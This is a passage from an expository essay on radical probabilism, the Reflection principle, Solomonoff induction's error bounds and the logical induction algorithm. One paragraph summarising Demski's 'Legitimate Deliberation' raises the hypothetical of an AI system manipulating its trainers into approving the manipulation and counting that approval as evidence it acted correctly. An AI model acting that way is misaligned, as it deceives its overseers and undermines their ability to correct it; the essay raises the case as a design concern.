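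In these theorems, the person herself gives probability 1 to her credences converging. That does not guarantee that they will converge, or that they will converge to the truth. *Radical Probabilism* contains an example in which they don't converge, although Demski uses it for another purpose. Someone is sure that a coin is biased and gives credence 1/2 to each of two hypotheses: that its probability of heads is 1/3, and that it is 2/3. In fact the coin is fair. Whenever the numbers of heads and tails are equal, both credences return to 1/2. The next toss then moves each credence by 1/6, one up and the other down. With probability 1, a fair coin brings the two counts level infinitely often, so her credences never converge.

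Demski presents this as a failure of classical Bayesianism and says that radical probabilism requires convergence without assuming that the truth is among the hypotheses. But the woman with the coin updates by conditioning, so she satisfies the martingale property and every other premise of the theorem. She is certain her credences will converge because she is certain the coin is not fair. So Skyrms and Zabell's results give the radical probabilist no advantage over her.

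Demski gives a different proof, which he attributes to logical induction. If the credences swing forever, the opponent who buys low and sells high can make unlimited gains, and Demski treats this as proof of irrationality. This is not a Dutch book in the older sense, because the opponent could be left holding a worthless ticket. Demski's betting argument for calibration also needs an opponent who risks some money. So whether a radical probabilist's credences must converge depends on which opponents we think she should be safe from.

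### Should you trust your future self?

If P(Q(A) = r) is above 0, we can divide both sides of Skyrms's equation by it:

P(A | Q(A) = r) = r.

Her credence in A today, conditional on her credence in A tomorrow being r, must be r. Bas van Fraassen called this principle Reflection and defended it as a requirement of rationality in 1984. The statistician Michael Goldstein had argued for it a year earlier. Reflection is stronger than the martingale property, which only concerns the average of her possible future credences.

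Taken at face value, Reflection is hard to believe. In Maher's example, you are sure that you can't drive safely after ten drinks, but also sure that after ten drinks you would think you could. Reflection requires you to defer to that later opinion. If you already know that you will have ten drinks tonight, it implies that you should be certain now that you can drive safely afterwards. Demski's example is a psychedelic pill that rewrites a person's beliefs arbitrarily. In *Legitimate Deliberation*, he also says he wouldn't defer to the opinion he will have in a year about what he had for lunch yesterday.

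The betting argument still applies to the drinker. Suppose the chance of her having ten drinks is 1/2. The first bet, which she makes while sober, wins her 2 if she gets drunk and can't drive safely, loses her 2 if she gets drunk and can, and loses her 1 if she stays sober. Her expected gain is 0.5 by her sober credences. If she does get drunk, the opponent offers a second bet, which she then finds attractive, that wins her 1 if she can drive safely and loses her 3 if she can't. She loses exactly 1 overall in every case.

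Maher again answers that she would foresee this and refuse the first bet. Skyrms replies that the opponent may offer the second bet anyway. In that case, by her sober credences, the second bet alone would cost her 3 with probability 1/2, or 1.5 on average, so those credences rightly favour accepting the first bet as well and losing a certain 1. The loss arises because she will trade while drunk, and it gives her no reason to adopt the drunken opinion in advance. Skyrms agrees that rationality does not always require coherence over time. He doesn't think Ulysses, who knew what the Sirens' song would do to his judgement, should have changed his earlier credences to match.

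Van Fraassen's second defence of Reflection appealed to integrity, comparing a credence to a promise. Saying that you might promise to marry someone and then not do it would undermine your integrity, and he thought it equally bad to say that you might come to have credence r in A and yet not stand behind it now. Maher accepts that a credence is a kind of commitment, but only a commitment to choose accordingly while you hold it. On his view, someone who violates Reflection is more like a woman who says that, if she ever did decide to marry this man, her decision would be foolish, than like one who says she will break a future commitment.

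### Which changes count as thinking?

Demski responds to the pill example by saying that a radical probabilist has some idea of a good reasoning process and trusts the future outputs of that process, not whatever she happens to believe next. She can trust the beliefs she would reach by continuing the process for another hour, but not those the pill would give her, because the pill interrupts it. When a reader asked how this followed from the axioms, Demski conceded that it didn't, and that he was giving what he saw as their sensible interpretation.

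The concession matters because Q in Skyrms's derivation stands for tomorrow's credences, whether they come from thinking or from swallowing a pill. A person who expects to take the pill but refuses to defer to its effects can be made to lose money by the same bets that establish the martingale property. So anyone who accepts Demski's answer has to say that such losses show irrationality only when the person endorses the process that changes their credences.

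Jeffrey had similarly suggested that Reflection should apply only to "reasonable" changes of belief. Maher thinks this fails whichever way we define "reasonable". We might define it by the cause of the change, and accept testimony but not drugs. But a persuasive friend might convince you of how a coin will land without having any idea himself, and you could know this in advance. And if you believed that a benevolent genie would make the coin land however a drug led you to expect, you should trust the drug. Or we might call a change reasonable when you regard it as learning something. Maher argues that regarding a change as learning is the same as satisfying Reflection with respect to it, so the restricted principle would be impossible to violate.

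Maher's notion of learning does have one advantage for a radical probabilist, because it doesn't require new evidence. You may not know the square root of 289 but think that, if you worked at it, you would settle on a number and be right to trust it. You can satisfy Reflection towards that change although you will observe nothing. A rule that allowed credences to change only on new evidence would make it irrational to do the sum. (Strict coherence would require you to know the answer already, so the example also goes beyond what Jeffrey's own theory allows.)

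Maher holds that it is usually irrational to choose a change of belief that you don't trust. Suppose you can bet on a coin toss, winning $1 if you are right and losing $2 if you are wrong. At a credence of 1/2, you should decline. Now suppose a free drug would make you certain of one result or the other, so that you would bet. By your present credences, you would still have only an even chance of being right. Taking the drug therefore has an expected return of −$0.50, so you shouldn't take it. Maher proves more generally that, other things being equal, you can never do better by choosing a change that violates Reflection over one that satisfies it.

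It can be rational to choose to become overconfident when other things are not equal. Suppose you can bet on a coin toss, winning $1 if you are right and losing $2 if you are wrong. You think it 90 per cent likely that a friend will correctly foresee the result, but you expect to be certain of whatever he tells you, which would make you overconfident. Your expected return is still 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70 if you talk to him and zero if you don't, so it is rational to talk to him.

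In *Legitimate Deliberation*, Demski separates what a person does endorse from what she ought to endorse, and calls reasoning she ought to endorse "legitimate". The essay is about when people could trust the conclusions of an AI system. If such a system endorsed all its future beliefs, it might manipulate its trainers into approving of the manipulation, and count their approval as evidence that it had acted correctly. Demski therefore wants the system to trust its future beliefs selectively, according to how legitimate it estimates them to be. This avoids the half of Maher's dilemma in which the standard is empty, because one can be wrong about which reasoning is legitimate. The drawback is that there is no short test for legitimacy. Demski lists dozens of marks of legitimate reasoning, from logical validity to the absence of any desired conclusion, and assumes that no simple theory will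 capture them all, though he is open to one.

Zynda (2006) argues in *Radical Probabilism Revisited* that Jeffrey's view can meet two main challenges. The first is that it seems inconsistent to call probabilities subjective while calling some probability judgements better than others. The second is that decision theory, understood in Jeffrey's way, would have no authority over how anyone ought to think or act.

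Maher's examples suggest how much a subjective theory can do by itself. You can criticise the coin drug using only your present credences, and that criticism bears on whether to take it. It is harder to criticise somebody else. Demski points out that two people can be perfectly rational by radical probabilist standards and yet never trust each other's judgement, however long either of them thinks. He does expect them to agree eventually on questions where they get good feedback. On other questions, neither has any reason to regard the other's conclusions as a continuation of their own thinking. If one of them woke up with the other's credences, the change would be as disruptive as taking the pill.

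## What does Solomonoff induction guarantee, and under what conditions?

Solomonoff kept every assumption about updating that Jeffrey gave up, and these assumptions make it possible to prove a limit on how much error his method's predictions will contain. The task is sequential prediction, in which bits (0s and 1s) arrive one at a time, and before each one the predictor gives a probability that it will be a 1.

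### A mixture of programs

Consider a predictor with only three hypotheses. It gives weight 1/2 to "every bit is 1", weight 1/4 to "the bits alternate, starting with 1", and weight 1/4 to "a fair coin produces the bits". Its probability for a sequence is the weighted average of the probabilities under the three hypotheses. To predict the next bit, we divide the probability of the sequence extended by a 1 by the probability of the sequence so far. Suppose that only 1s arrive:

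| Bits so far | Probability of those bits | Probability that the next bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.875 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.643 |
| 11 | 0.5625 | 0.944 |
| 111 | 0.5313 | 0.971 |

The prediction dips after the first bit because the alternating hypothesis is still possible and implies that the next bit is 0. The second 1 rules it out. Dividing the two probabilities conditions on the bits observed so far.

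The predictor takes a weighted average of its hypotheses' predictions rather than selecting one hypothesis. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Vitányi and Li, 2008) illustrates why this matters with a coin whose probability of heads is either 1/3 or 2/3. If the first value has credence 2/3, it is the best single hypothesis, but the best prediction for heads is the weighted average, 4/9.

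Solomonoff applied the same method to every process that a computer program can describe. *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964) based the prior probability of a sequence on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal machine (a computer that can run any program) print it. The paper contained few rigorous results. Leonid Levin made the framework precise around 1970, and Solomonoff published his main theorem about prediction errors in 1978.

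The modern definition of the universal semimeasure, written M, is

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x.

To avoid counting a program twice, we end it at the last bit needed to print x. If the machine's input bits are fair coin flips, the input begins with any given n-bit program with probability 2^(−n). So M(x) is the probability that the machine's output begins with x when its input is random.

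The hypotheses need not be deterministic. The opening flips may happen to spell out instructions for simulating a biased coin, and the machine can then use the remaining flips as its source of randomness. This suggests another way to write M, as a mixture like the one in the table:

M(x) = the sum of w(ν) × ν(x) over all processes ν that a program can describe.

Here ν(x) is the probability that the process ν produces x, and the weight w(ν) is about 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. A process whose shortest program is 20 bits long gets 1,024 times the weight of one that needs 30 bits. Hutter (2000) states in *Error Bounds for Universal Solomonoff Sequence Prediction* that the two forms are equal up to a constant factor.

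M is not quite a probability distribution. Some programs print "11" and then run forever without printing anything more. They contribute to M(11) but not to M(110) or M(111), so M(110) + M(111) is less than M(11). A function that allows this shortfall is called a semimeasure, while a measure requires the two sides to be equal. Because of the shortfall, the predictions M(x0)/M(x) and M(x1)/M(x) add up to less than 1. Someone who used them as credences would be open to a Dutch book, since she would sell a $1 ticket on each possible next bit for less than $1 in total and then have to pay out $1.

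Solomonoff (2003), in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, rescales M's two predictions at every step so that they add up to 1. Others have interpreted the missing probability as the chance that the sequence ends. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, is unconvinced, because if the data could really end, one could encode that in the bits themselves. He regards semimeasures mainly as a formal necessity. No program can list all and only the computable measures, but a program can list the semimeasures that computers can approximate from below, and M belongs to that larger class.

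### From domination to error bounds

In the three-hypothesis example, the fair coin had weight 1/4. The mixture's probability for any sequence is therefore at least a quarter of the fair coin's probability for it, because the other two terms in the sum cannot be negative. In the same way, for any computable measure μ and any sequence x,

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) × μ(x).

This is domination. The constant depends on μ but not on x, so it stays the same however long the sequence becomes.

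Domination limits how badly M can do in comparison with any computable predictor. Suppose we charge a predictor −log₂ q bits whenever it gave probability q to the bit that arrived. It pays nothing if it was certain and right, 1 bit if it said 1/2, and more without limit as q approaches 0. Its total loss on x is then −log₂ of the probability it gave to the whole of x. Taking logarithms of the inequality gives

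loss of M on x ≤ loss of μ on x + K(μ).

This bound holds for every sequence, whatever produced it. If a computable predictor has a 100-bit program, M's total log loss never exceeds that predictor's by more than 100 bits.

The guarantee is stronger when the sequence itself is computable, such as the binary digits of pi. The measure μ that gives this sequence probability 1 is then computable too, so M gives the first n bits a probability of at least 2^(−K(μ)), for every n. A predictor that gives each bit probability 1/2 gives them only 2^(−n), which shrinks towards 0. M's probability for the first n bits is the product of the probabilities it gives each bit in turn, and this product can stay above a fixed positive number only if those probabilities approach 1. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* shows that the amounts by which they fall short of 1 add up to at most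 K(μ) ln 2 over the whole sequence, or about 69.3 if K(μ) is 100 bits.

If μ is a noisy process, nobody can predict every bit, and the best one can hope for is to match μ's own probabilities. Solomonoff's theorem of 1978 says that M comes close to them. Suppose that μ is computable and produces the data. At each step, take the difference between M's probability for a 1 and μ's, and square it. Then

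expected total of the squared differences ≤ K(μ) × ln 2 / 2,

where the expectation is over the sequences that μ might produce.

The proof needs only domination and the standard inequality that the squared difference at each step is at most half the relative entropy. The relative entropy is the average, by μ's probabilities, of the logarithm of the ratio of μ's probability for the next bit to M's. Along a sequence x, these logarithms sum to ln(μ(x)/M(x)), which is at most K(μ) ln 2 by domination, so the expected sum of the squared differences is at most half of K(μ) ln 2.

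Suppose the process has a complexity of 100 bits. The expected total squared error is at most 100 × 0.693 / 2, or about 34.7. A step at which M is off by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to the total, so the expected number of such steps is at most about 3,470. For errors of 0.01 or more, the bound is about 347,000 steps. M may do much better than these bounds. If we define M by its programs rather than by its weights, the bound on total error also includes an additive constant that depends on the machine.

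Because the total error is finite, the errors in individual bits generally shrink faster than 1/n, but large errors can still occur if they become increasingly rare. Solomonoff concludes that the errors must shrink faster than 1/n, without allowing for these exceptions. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) states more carefully that, for deterministic sequences, the error at step t is below 1/t for all but a vanishing fraction of steps.

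The theorem also doesn't specify when the errors occur. Solomonoff imagines asking a related system questions about algebra until it makes few mistakes, then switching suddenly to linguistics, where it will do badly at first. This doesn't contradict the bound, because a process that can answer questions on both subjects has a much longer description than one that can answer only algebra questions, so the bound allows more total error.

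Accurate probabilities do not guarantee correct guesses. According to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, guessing with M leads to only finitely many mistakes on a computable sequence. On a noisy sequence, even someone who knew μ would keep making mistakes forever, and the number of extra mistakes from using M grows only as the square root of the number that person makes.

### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

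Solomonoff's theorem assumes that the process producing the data is one of those in the mixture. Bayesians call this assumption realisability, or say that the prior contains a grain of truth. The loss bound holds even when this assumption fails.

The woman who was sure that a fair coin's probability of heads was either 1/3 or 2/3 shows what can happen when the true hypothesis is not among those considered. Her credences never converge, and most of the time they are badly wrong. Each head doubles her odds on 2/3 and each tail halves them, so if she starts at even odds, she favours 2/3 by 1,024 to 1 when heads are ten ahead. After 10,000 tosses, one side typically leads by about 100, and she favours the corresponding false hypothesis by about 2^100 to 1. With probability 1, the other side later gets a lead just as large, and she becomes just as sure of the other false hypothesis.

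She still satisfies a loss bound, never falling more than 1 bit behind the better hypothesis, because each started with weight 1/2. But both hypotheses predict badly. With a lead of 100 after 10,000 tosses, her total loss is about 10,800 bits, while someone who assigned probability 1/2 every time would have lost 10,000. If she had given just 1 per cent of her credence to the coin being fair, she would never have fallen more than log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, behind that person.

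Adding the missing hypothesis helps only if one knows which hypothesis is missing. In *Radical Probabilism*, the classical Bayesian suggests Laplace's rule of succession, which works for a coin of any bias. After h heads in n tosses, it gives the next head a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2). Jeffrey answers with a coin that lands heads 5 times, then tails 25 times, then heads 125 times, with each run five times as long as the last. The rule's predictions swing forever between values near 1/6 and 5/6. The Bayesian can add a hypothesis for this pattern too, but Jeffrey can then look for another pattern that the enlarged set of hypotheses misses.

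No opponent can defeat Solomonoff's mixture M in this game by stating a computable rule. M already gives positive weight to every pattern that a program can generate, including Jeffrey's runs, which a short program prints, and patterns that nobody has thought of. Its total error on each of these patterns is therefore finite. This is a large part of M's appeal, and it is why Vitányi and Li call Solomonoff's method a "perfect" theory of induction (the quotation marks are theirs).

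The worry applies again if no program describes the true process. Sterkenburg finds it hard to evaluate the reply that nature is computable. He quotes the statistician Mark Schervish, who remarked that, as far as he knows, nature is not "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are".

M can still predict well when the process generating the data is uncomputable. Suppose that a coin's probability of heads is a number whose digits no program can print. Solomonoff's theorem doesn't apply, but Laplace's rule is computable and will converge to the true probability. M's total loss exceeds that of Laplace's rule by at most a fixed number of bits, so its average extra loss per toss, compared with someone who knew the bias, approaches zero.

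M does much worse on some other uncomputable sequences. Suppose that each new bit is whichever one M gives the lower probability. That probability is at most 1/2, so M loses at least 1 bit per step and never learns. No program can print this sequence, since otherwise M would learn to predict it. M still keeps up with every computable predictor, as the loss bound guarantees, but only because they all do badly on this sequence. One with a 100-bit program, for example, must lose at least n − 100 bits over the first n steps, which is hardly better than guessing.

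### A world that contains the predictor

A predictor would face such a sequence if an opponent could work out its predictions and wanted to defeat them. *Embedded World-Models*, an essay from a series by Demski and Scott Garrabrant for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of a map of a road that is still under construction. If the builders see the map and build the road to prove it wrong, no map can be accurate. Two rock-paper-scissors players trying to predict and outwit each other are in a similar position.

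If both players predict with M, their moves depend on M, which no program can compute. So neither player can assume that a computable process produces the other's moves, and realisability fails even if physics is computable. The Bayesian in *Radical Probabilism* replies that a prior doesn't need to contain the truth as long as it contains a best hypothesis, because the predictor will converge to that hypothesis. In rock-paper-scissors, the best hypothesis would be that the opponent picks rock, paper or scissors at random, each with probability 1/3. Demski has Jeffrey answer that a class of hypotheses may have no best member, and then convergence isn't guaranteed.

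MIRI describes a partial solution called reflective oracles. An ordinary oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer, such as whether a given program ever halts, but it cannot answer them about machines that use the oracle. A reflective oracle can, because it answers at random wherever a definite answer would produce a contradiction. With a reflective oracle, players can give positive probability to each other's true behaviour, but they still need unlimited computing power and still know all the consequences of their beliefs.

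Demski and Garrabrant's main concern is that a predictor using M has to be much larger than the world it predicts, whereas any real reasoner is a small part of its world. The possibility of an uncomputable world concerns them less. They argue that M does not assume that the world is computable, only that its competitors are, which is all that the loss bound requires. But that bound covers only predictive accuracy. They warn that without realisability, a Bayesian's credences in hypotheses may fluctuate for ever, her probabilities may be badly calibrated, and her estimates of averages or hidden causes may be wrong.

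### Why no computer can run it

Sterkenburg presents the loss bound as a possible answer to the problem of induction, similar to one that the philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed. We cannot show that induction will succeed, but we might show that it succeeds if any available method does. M seems to meet this standard if the available methods are those that a computer can carry out, but M is not computable, so it isn't one of those methods.

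Any predictor with Solomonoff's guarantee, that it converges to the right answer on every computable sequence, must be uncomputable. The argument goes back to Hilary Putnam in 1963. If a program computed such a predictor, another program could run it at each step and choose as the next bit one to which the predictor gives probability 1/2 or less. The resulting sequence would be computable, but the predictor would never converge to the right answer on it.

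We can at least approximate M(x) by running more and more programs for longer and longer, and adding up the weights of those that have printed x. This total never decreases, and it approaches M(x). But a prediction is a ratio of two such numbers. As both rise, the ratio may go up or down, and we never know how close it is to its final value. To make a prediction, we have to stop at some point. If we use a computable rule to decide when to stop, we get a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it.

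*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) adds that different computable approximations do not always converge with one another. The paper concludes that Solomonoff's defenders must either use approximations and lose universal convergence, or keep universal convergence and accept that the method cannot guide any actual reasoner.

Sterkenburg also asks why we should choose M if we accept an uncomputable predictor. A plain mixture of all the computable measures would also converge on every computable process, and its probabilities for the next symbol would always sum to one, while M's can sum to less. M's only advantage is that we can approximate its probabilities for whole sequences from below, but we can't approximate its predictions that way.

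### Which universal machine?

The length of a program depends on the programming language, so each universal machine has a different M. Any universal machine can imitate another by running an interpreter, a program that translates between the two languages. Switching machines therefore changes the complexity of every process by at most a constant, about the length of the interpreter, a result called the invariance theorem. The constant may be large in practice. A 1,000-bit interpreter can add up to about 347 to the limit on total squared error, ten times the limit we found for a process of 100 bits.

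Solomonoff regards this freedom as useful. A researcher who thinks certain concepts will help can choose a machine that gives them short codes. This lowers the complexity of the processes she expects, and therefore the error she should expect. But it also makes M look much less neutral and much more like an ordinary subjective prior.

If the true process is computable, the predictions of any two versions of M, each based on a different machine, will almost surely converge, though this may take a long time. Sterkenburg points out that for any two versions there are also sequences on which their predictions never converge. He also notes that any computable prediction method counts as an approximation to M for some choice of machine. Advice to approximate M therefore doesn't exclude any computable method until someone has chosen the machine.

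He is equally doubtful that Solomonoff's theory justifies Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer simpler hypotheses. M does give more weight to processes with shorter programs, but the proof of convergence uses only domination, which holds for any set of positive weights. If we reshuffled the weights so that some complicated process got a large one, M would still converge on every computable process, though faster on that one and more slowly on some simple ones. M converges quickly on simple processes because they have larger weights, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that the world is simple by the standards of the machine we chose.

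## How does logical induction assign and revise probabilities?

Putnam showed that no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring their method to compete only with betting strategies that run quickly. The method itself may take far longer to run than any of those strategies. A computer can therefore carry it out, at least in principle.

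A logical inductor gives a credence to every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, and revises these credences day by day as proofs come in, whereas Solomonoff induction predicts the next bit. We can picture a person filling in a large spreadsheet, with a row for each sentence and a new column each day. She has to write down her credences because she may not yet know an answer that she has the means to work out. For example, most people know that 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 is even, but they have to stop and count when there are many more 1s.

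### Prices, proofs and worlds

Each credence is also a price. If today's credence in A is 0.40, anyone can buy or sell shares in A for $0.40 each, and a share is worth $1 if A is true and nothing if A is false. These shares are like the tickets in the Dutch book arguments, except that we may never find out whether A is true.

The deductive process is a growing list of sentences that the reasoner takes as established. Formally, it is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, each containing the one before. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) with a proof of at most n characters.

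We also need a way to value shares in sentences that are not on the list. A world is an assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence. It is consistent with today's list if it makes everything on the list true and obeys the rules for "not", "and", "or" and the other connectives. It need not obey the rest of mathematics. In some worlds, for example, the 87,653rd digit of pi is both a 7 and an 8, and these worlds stay consistent with the list until it contains enough theorems to exclude them. A reasoner with limited time cannot always tell that such worlds are impossible, but she can check the connectives for any finite number of sentences.

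*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) objects that this treatment ignores the inner structure of sentences about "some" and "all", and so leaves entirely unexplained how "this number has the property" bears on "some number has the property". That seems too strong, because the implication from the first to the second is a theorem, so it eventually appears on the list and then holds in every remaining world. The objection is stronger for general claims. For each number, the list may eventually include the sentence that it has the property, while the credence that all numbers have it stays below 1. Garrabrant and colleagues accept this limitation because no computable method can be coherent in the limit and also always become certain of a general claim when all its instances are confirmed.

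### Exploiting the market

A trader is a betting strategy that buys or sells shares each day, in amounts that may depend on that day's prices and all earlier ones. The criterion concerns traders that run in polynomial time, meaning the time they need to write down their strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n¹⁰⁰.

Suppose that "1 + 1 = 2" costs $0.90, "1 + 1 ≠ 2" costs $0.05, and Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, costs $0.98. A trader buys four shares of the first sentence, sells three of the second and sells one of the third. It pays $3.60 and receives $1.13, so it has spent $2.47. What the trades are worth depends on the world:

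| World | Shares bought pay | Trader owes on shares sold | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 = 2, Goldbach false | $4 | $0 | +$1.53 |
| 1 + 1 = 2, Goldbach true | $4 | $1 | +$0.53 |
| 1 + 1 ≠ 2, Goldbach false | $0 | $3 | −$5.47 |
| 1 + 1 ≠ 2, Goldbach true | $0 | $4 | −$6.47 |

Until "1 + 1 = 2" is on the list, all four rows count, and the trader may have lost as much as $6.47. Once it appears, the last two rows no longer count, and the trader has gained at least $0.53, even if nobody ever settles Goldbach's conjecture.

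To decide whether a trader exploits the market, each day we add up all its trades to date and value them in every world consistent with that day's list. The trader exploits the market if, across all days and worlds, its possible losses are bounded but its possible gains are not. Suppose a share in "1 + 1 = 2" costs $0.50 every day forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem appears on the list on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5 and gains another $0.50 on every later day, so it exploits the market.

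The logical induction criterion is that no polynomial-time trader exploits the market. A logical inductor is any computable sequence of prices that meets this criterion for a given deductive process.

A trader can exploit a market without knowing what any sentence means. Suppose A costs $0.40 and not-A costs $0.50. Exactly one of them pays $1 in every consistent world, so buying one share of each for $0.90 gains $0.10 without risk. Prices that allow this forever fail the criterion. The trader can buy fractions of a share, so it can set its order for each sentence to 1 minus the total price in dollars. Here that is 0.10 of a share, for a gain of $0.01 a day. If the total were above $1, the same formula would give a negative order, and the trader would gain by selling.

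Prices that allow this arbitrage for a thousand days and never again can still satisfy the criterion, because $100 is a finite loss. We can replace a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days with any others, and it remains a logical inductor. So, strictly speaking, the criterion does not determine today's credences.

The logical induction criterion restricts how credences behave in the long run. Someone could give every sentence credence 0 until it appeared on the list of proved sentences and 1 afterwards. She would end up right about every theorem but would fail the criterion. Suppose a fast program writes down one theorem a day, but the proofs take longer and longer to arrive. A trader can buy the day's theorem whenever it costs less than $0.90, wait for the proof, and start again. It never risks more than $0.90 and gains at least $0.10 each time. The same argument works for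 any price below $1, so a logical inductor's credence in the nth theorem on day n must approach 1, however long the proof takes to arrive. For instance, a logical inductor can learn that a very slow program always prints 0, 1 or 2 long before anyone has run the program on the later inputs.

Similarly, if no trader can efficiently predict the digits of pi, the credence on day n that the nth digit is a 7 approaches 0.1 as n grows. Coherence ruled out this sensible credence for the 87,653rd digit. But the result is about the whole sequence of digits, so it does not guarantee a credence near 0.1 for that digit on any given day.

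### Why orders must change continuously

For each day, we can construct a sentence that means "my price today is below 50 cents", using the method Gödel used for sentences about their own provability. If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and buyers gain more than 50 cents a share. Otherwise, it is false and sellers gain at least 50 cents a share. A trader that bought below 50 cents and sold at every other price would therefore win every time. It could exploit any market by waiting for the list to settle each bet before making the next.

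Solomonoff's M has a similar weakness, but only on sequences that no program can print. Here the trader needs very little computing power because it has access to the price.

Garrabrant and colleagues prevent this by requiring each order to change continuously with the prices. A trader may buy one share at $0.49 or less and sell one at $0.51 or more, but its order can't jump from one to the other between those prices. If the order changes at a steady rate, the trader buys (0.50 − p) / 0.01 shares at price p, which is half a share at $0.495 and nothing at $0.50. At $0.50 the sentence is false and its shares are worthless, but this trader doesn't sell any.

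If each day n has a sentence saying that a logical inductor's credence in that very sentence on day n is below 0.5, the inductor's credence in the day's sentence approaches 0.5 as n grows. If the threshold is 0.8 instead, the credence approaches 0.8. You would face the same problem if a friend with a precise brain scanner asked how likely you think it is that your credence in this very claim will be below 80 per cent at ten tomorrow. Becoming sure of the claim would make it false, and coming to doubt it would make it true. Your credence is stable only when it is so close to 80 per cent that you can't tell which side it will be on.

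One could object that this only hides the problem, because anyone who reads the exact price knows whether the sentence is true, which makes 0.5 a poor credence for them. The usual reply is that continuity amounts to reading prices with limited precision. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer give this reply in *Defensive Forecasting* (2018; first version 2005) for a case devised by Dawid, in which the next bit is 1 whenever the forecast is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Their forecasts approach 0.5, and no observer with limited precision can detect anything wrong with them. To pass sharper tests, they say, the forecaster would apparently have to randomise. The reply is reasonable for observers with real instruments, but a logical inductor's safety from fast traders still depends on restricting them to continuous orders, because nothing could be safe from all fast traders.

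### Finding a safe price

The work of Vovk and colleagues is also a precursor of the logical induction algorithm. In each round of their game, a gambler announces how many shares he will buy at every possible price, and this number must change continuously with the price. The forecaster then chooses the price, and finally both learn the outcome. The forecaster can always stop the gambler from gaining:

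- If there is a price at which the gambler orders nothing, choose that price.
- If he buys at every price, choose $1, since no share is ever worth more.
- If he sells at every price, choose $0, since no share is ever worth less.

One of these cases must apply, because a continuous order cannot go from buying to selling without passing through zero. This method is called defensive forecasting. *Predictions as statements and decisions* traces it to a lemma by Levin about tests of randomness and a version of it for betting games that Takemura found in 2004.

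The method works whatever the outcomes are, but the quality of the forecasts depends on how strictly the gambler tests them. If he checks only that they are right on average, the forecaster can satisfy him by announcing only 0s and 1s, chosen so that the total error never exceeds 1. Logical induction therefore needs a much more demanding opponent, which its algorithm builds by combining all polynomial-time traders.

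### The algorithm

The algorithm begins by listing the traders as pairs of a program and a polynomial, because no general method can determine whether a given program runs in polynomial time. On day n, we run the program for at most the number of steps given by the polynomial at n. If it hasn't produced a valid order by then, it makes no trade that day. Every polynomial-time trader appears on this list.

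Next, the algorithm limits each trader's losses. Suppose a trader has a budget of $5 and has already lost $3 in some consistent world. If today's order could lose another $4 in that world, the algorithm cuts the order in half, so the trader can lose only the remaining $2. It repeats this calculation for every consistent world and uses the smallest fraction. If the trader's losses reach $5 in any of these worlds, it never trades again. Winnings add to the budget, so successful traders can place larger orders. The limit does not affect a trader whose losses would never have reached $5.

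We don't know how large a budget a successful trader needs, so the algorithm makes a copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget. It then combines all the copies into one large trader, giving the copy of trader k with a budget of b dollars a weight of 2^(−k−b). The sum is finite in practice because only the first n traders take part on day n and very large budgets don't change their orders.

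Even if every copy loses its whole budget, the combined trader loses at most $2, which is the sum of b × 2^(−k−b) over all k and b. If one copy could gain without limit, the combined trader could too, since it receives a fixed fraction of that gain and loses at most $2 on the other copies. So it is enough to find prices that the combined trader cannot exploit.

Suppose the combined trader contains only two traders, X and Y, and they trade in only one sentence. At price p, X orders 0.7 − p shares and Y orders 3(0.3 − p), where a negative number means selling. Together they order 1.6 − 4p, which is zero at p = 0.4. At that price X buys 0.3 of a share from Y. X gains $0.18 if the sentence is true and loses $0.12 if it is false. Y's results are the opposite, so the combined trader breaks even either way. The price is a weighted average of 0.7 and 0.3, the prices at which X and Y would stop trading.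 Y's price has three times the weight because Y's orders change three times as much as X's for the same change in p.

With many sentences, we can't find each price separately, because an order for one sentence may depend on the price of another. *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* extends the earlier theorem to many forecasts at once, and Garrabrant and colleagues give their own proof for sentences. They start from any set of prices, add to each price the number of shares the combined trader would order, and then change results above 1 to 1 and results below 0 to 0. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem implies that this rule leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the combined trader either doesn't trade in a sentence, buys it at $1, or sells it at $0, so it cannot gain in any world.

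Adding shares to prices makes no economic sense, but it proves that suitable prices exist. Applying the rule repeatedly doesn't find them, because with X and Y the price switches between 0 and 1 forever. The algorithm instead tries sets of fractions as prices until it finds one at which the combined trader gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n in any world. These gains total less than $1 however many days pass, so the combined trader cannot exploit the market, and therefore no polynomial-time trader can.

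The same figures limit how much each trader can win. The copy of trader number 10 with a budget of $5 has weight 2^(−15), or 1/32,768. The combined trader never gains more than $1, and the other copies' losses can offset at most $2 of this copy's weighted winnings, so the copy itself can never gain more than 3 × $32,768, or about $98,000. Domination similarly limits how far M can fall behind any computable predictor.

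### How the credences change

Each day the algorithm searches for new prices that are safe against that day's orders. It has no rule for updating yesterday's credences. The new prices may differ from the old ones for several reasons. New theorems rule out some worlds, which changes which trades the traders' budgets allow. Another trader joins. The existing traders may also place different orders because they have had longer to compute. Only the first reason depends on a new sentence appearing on the list.

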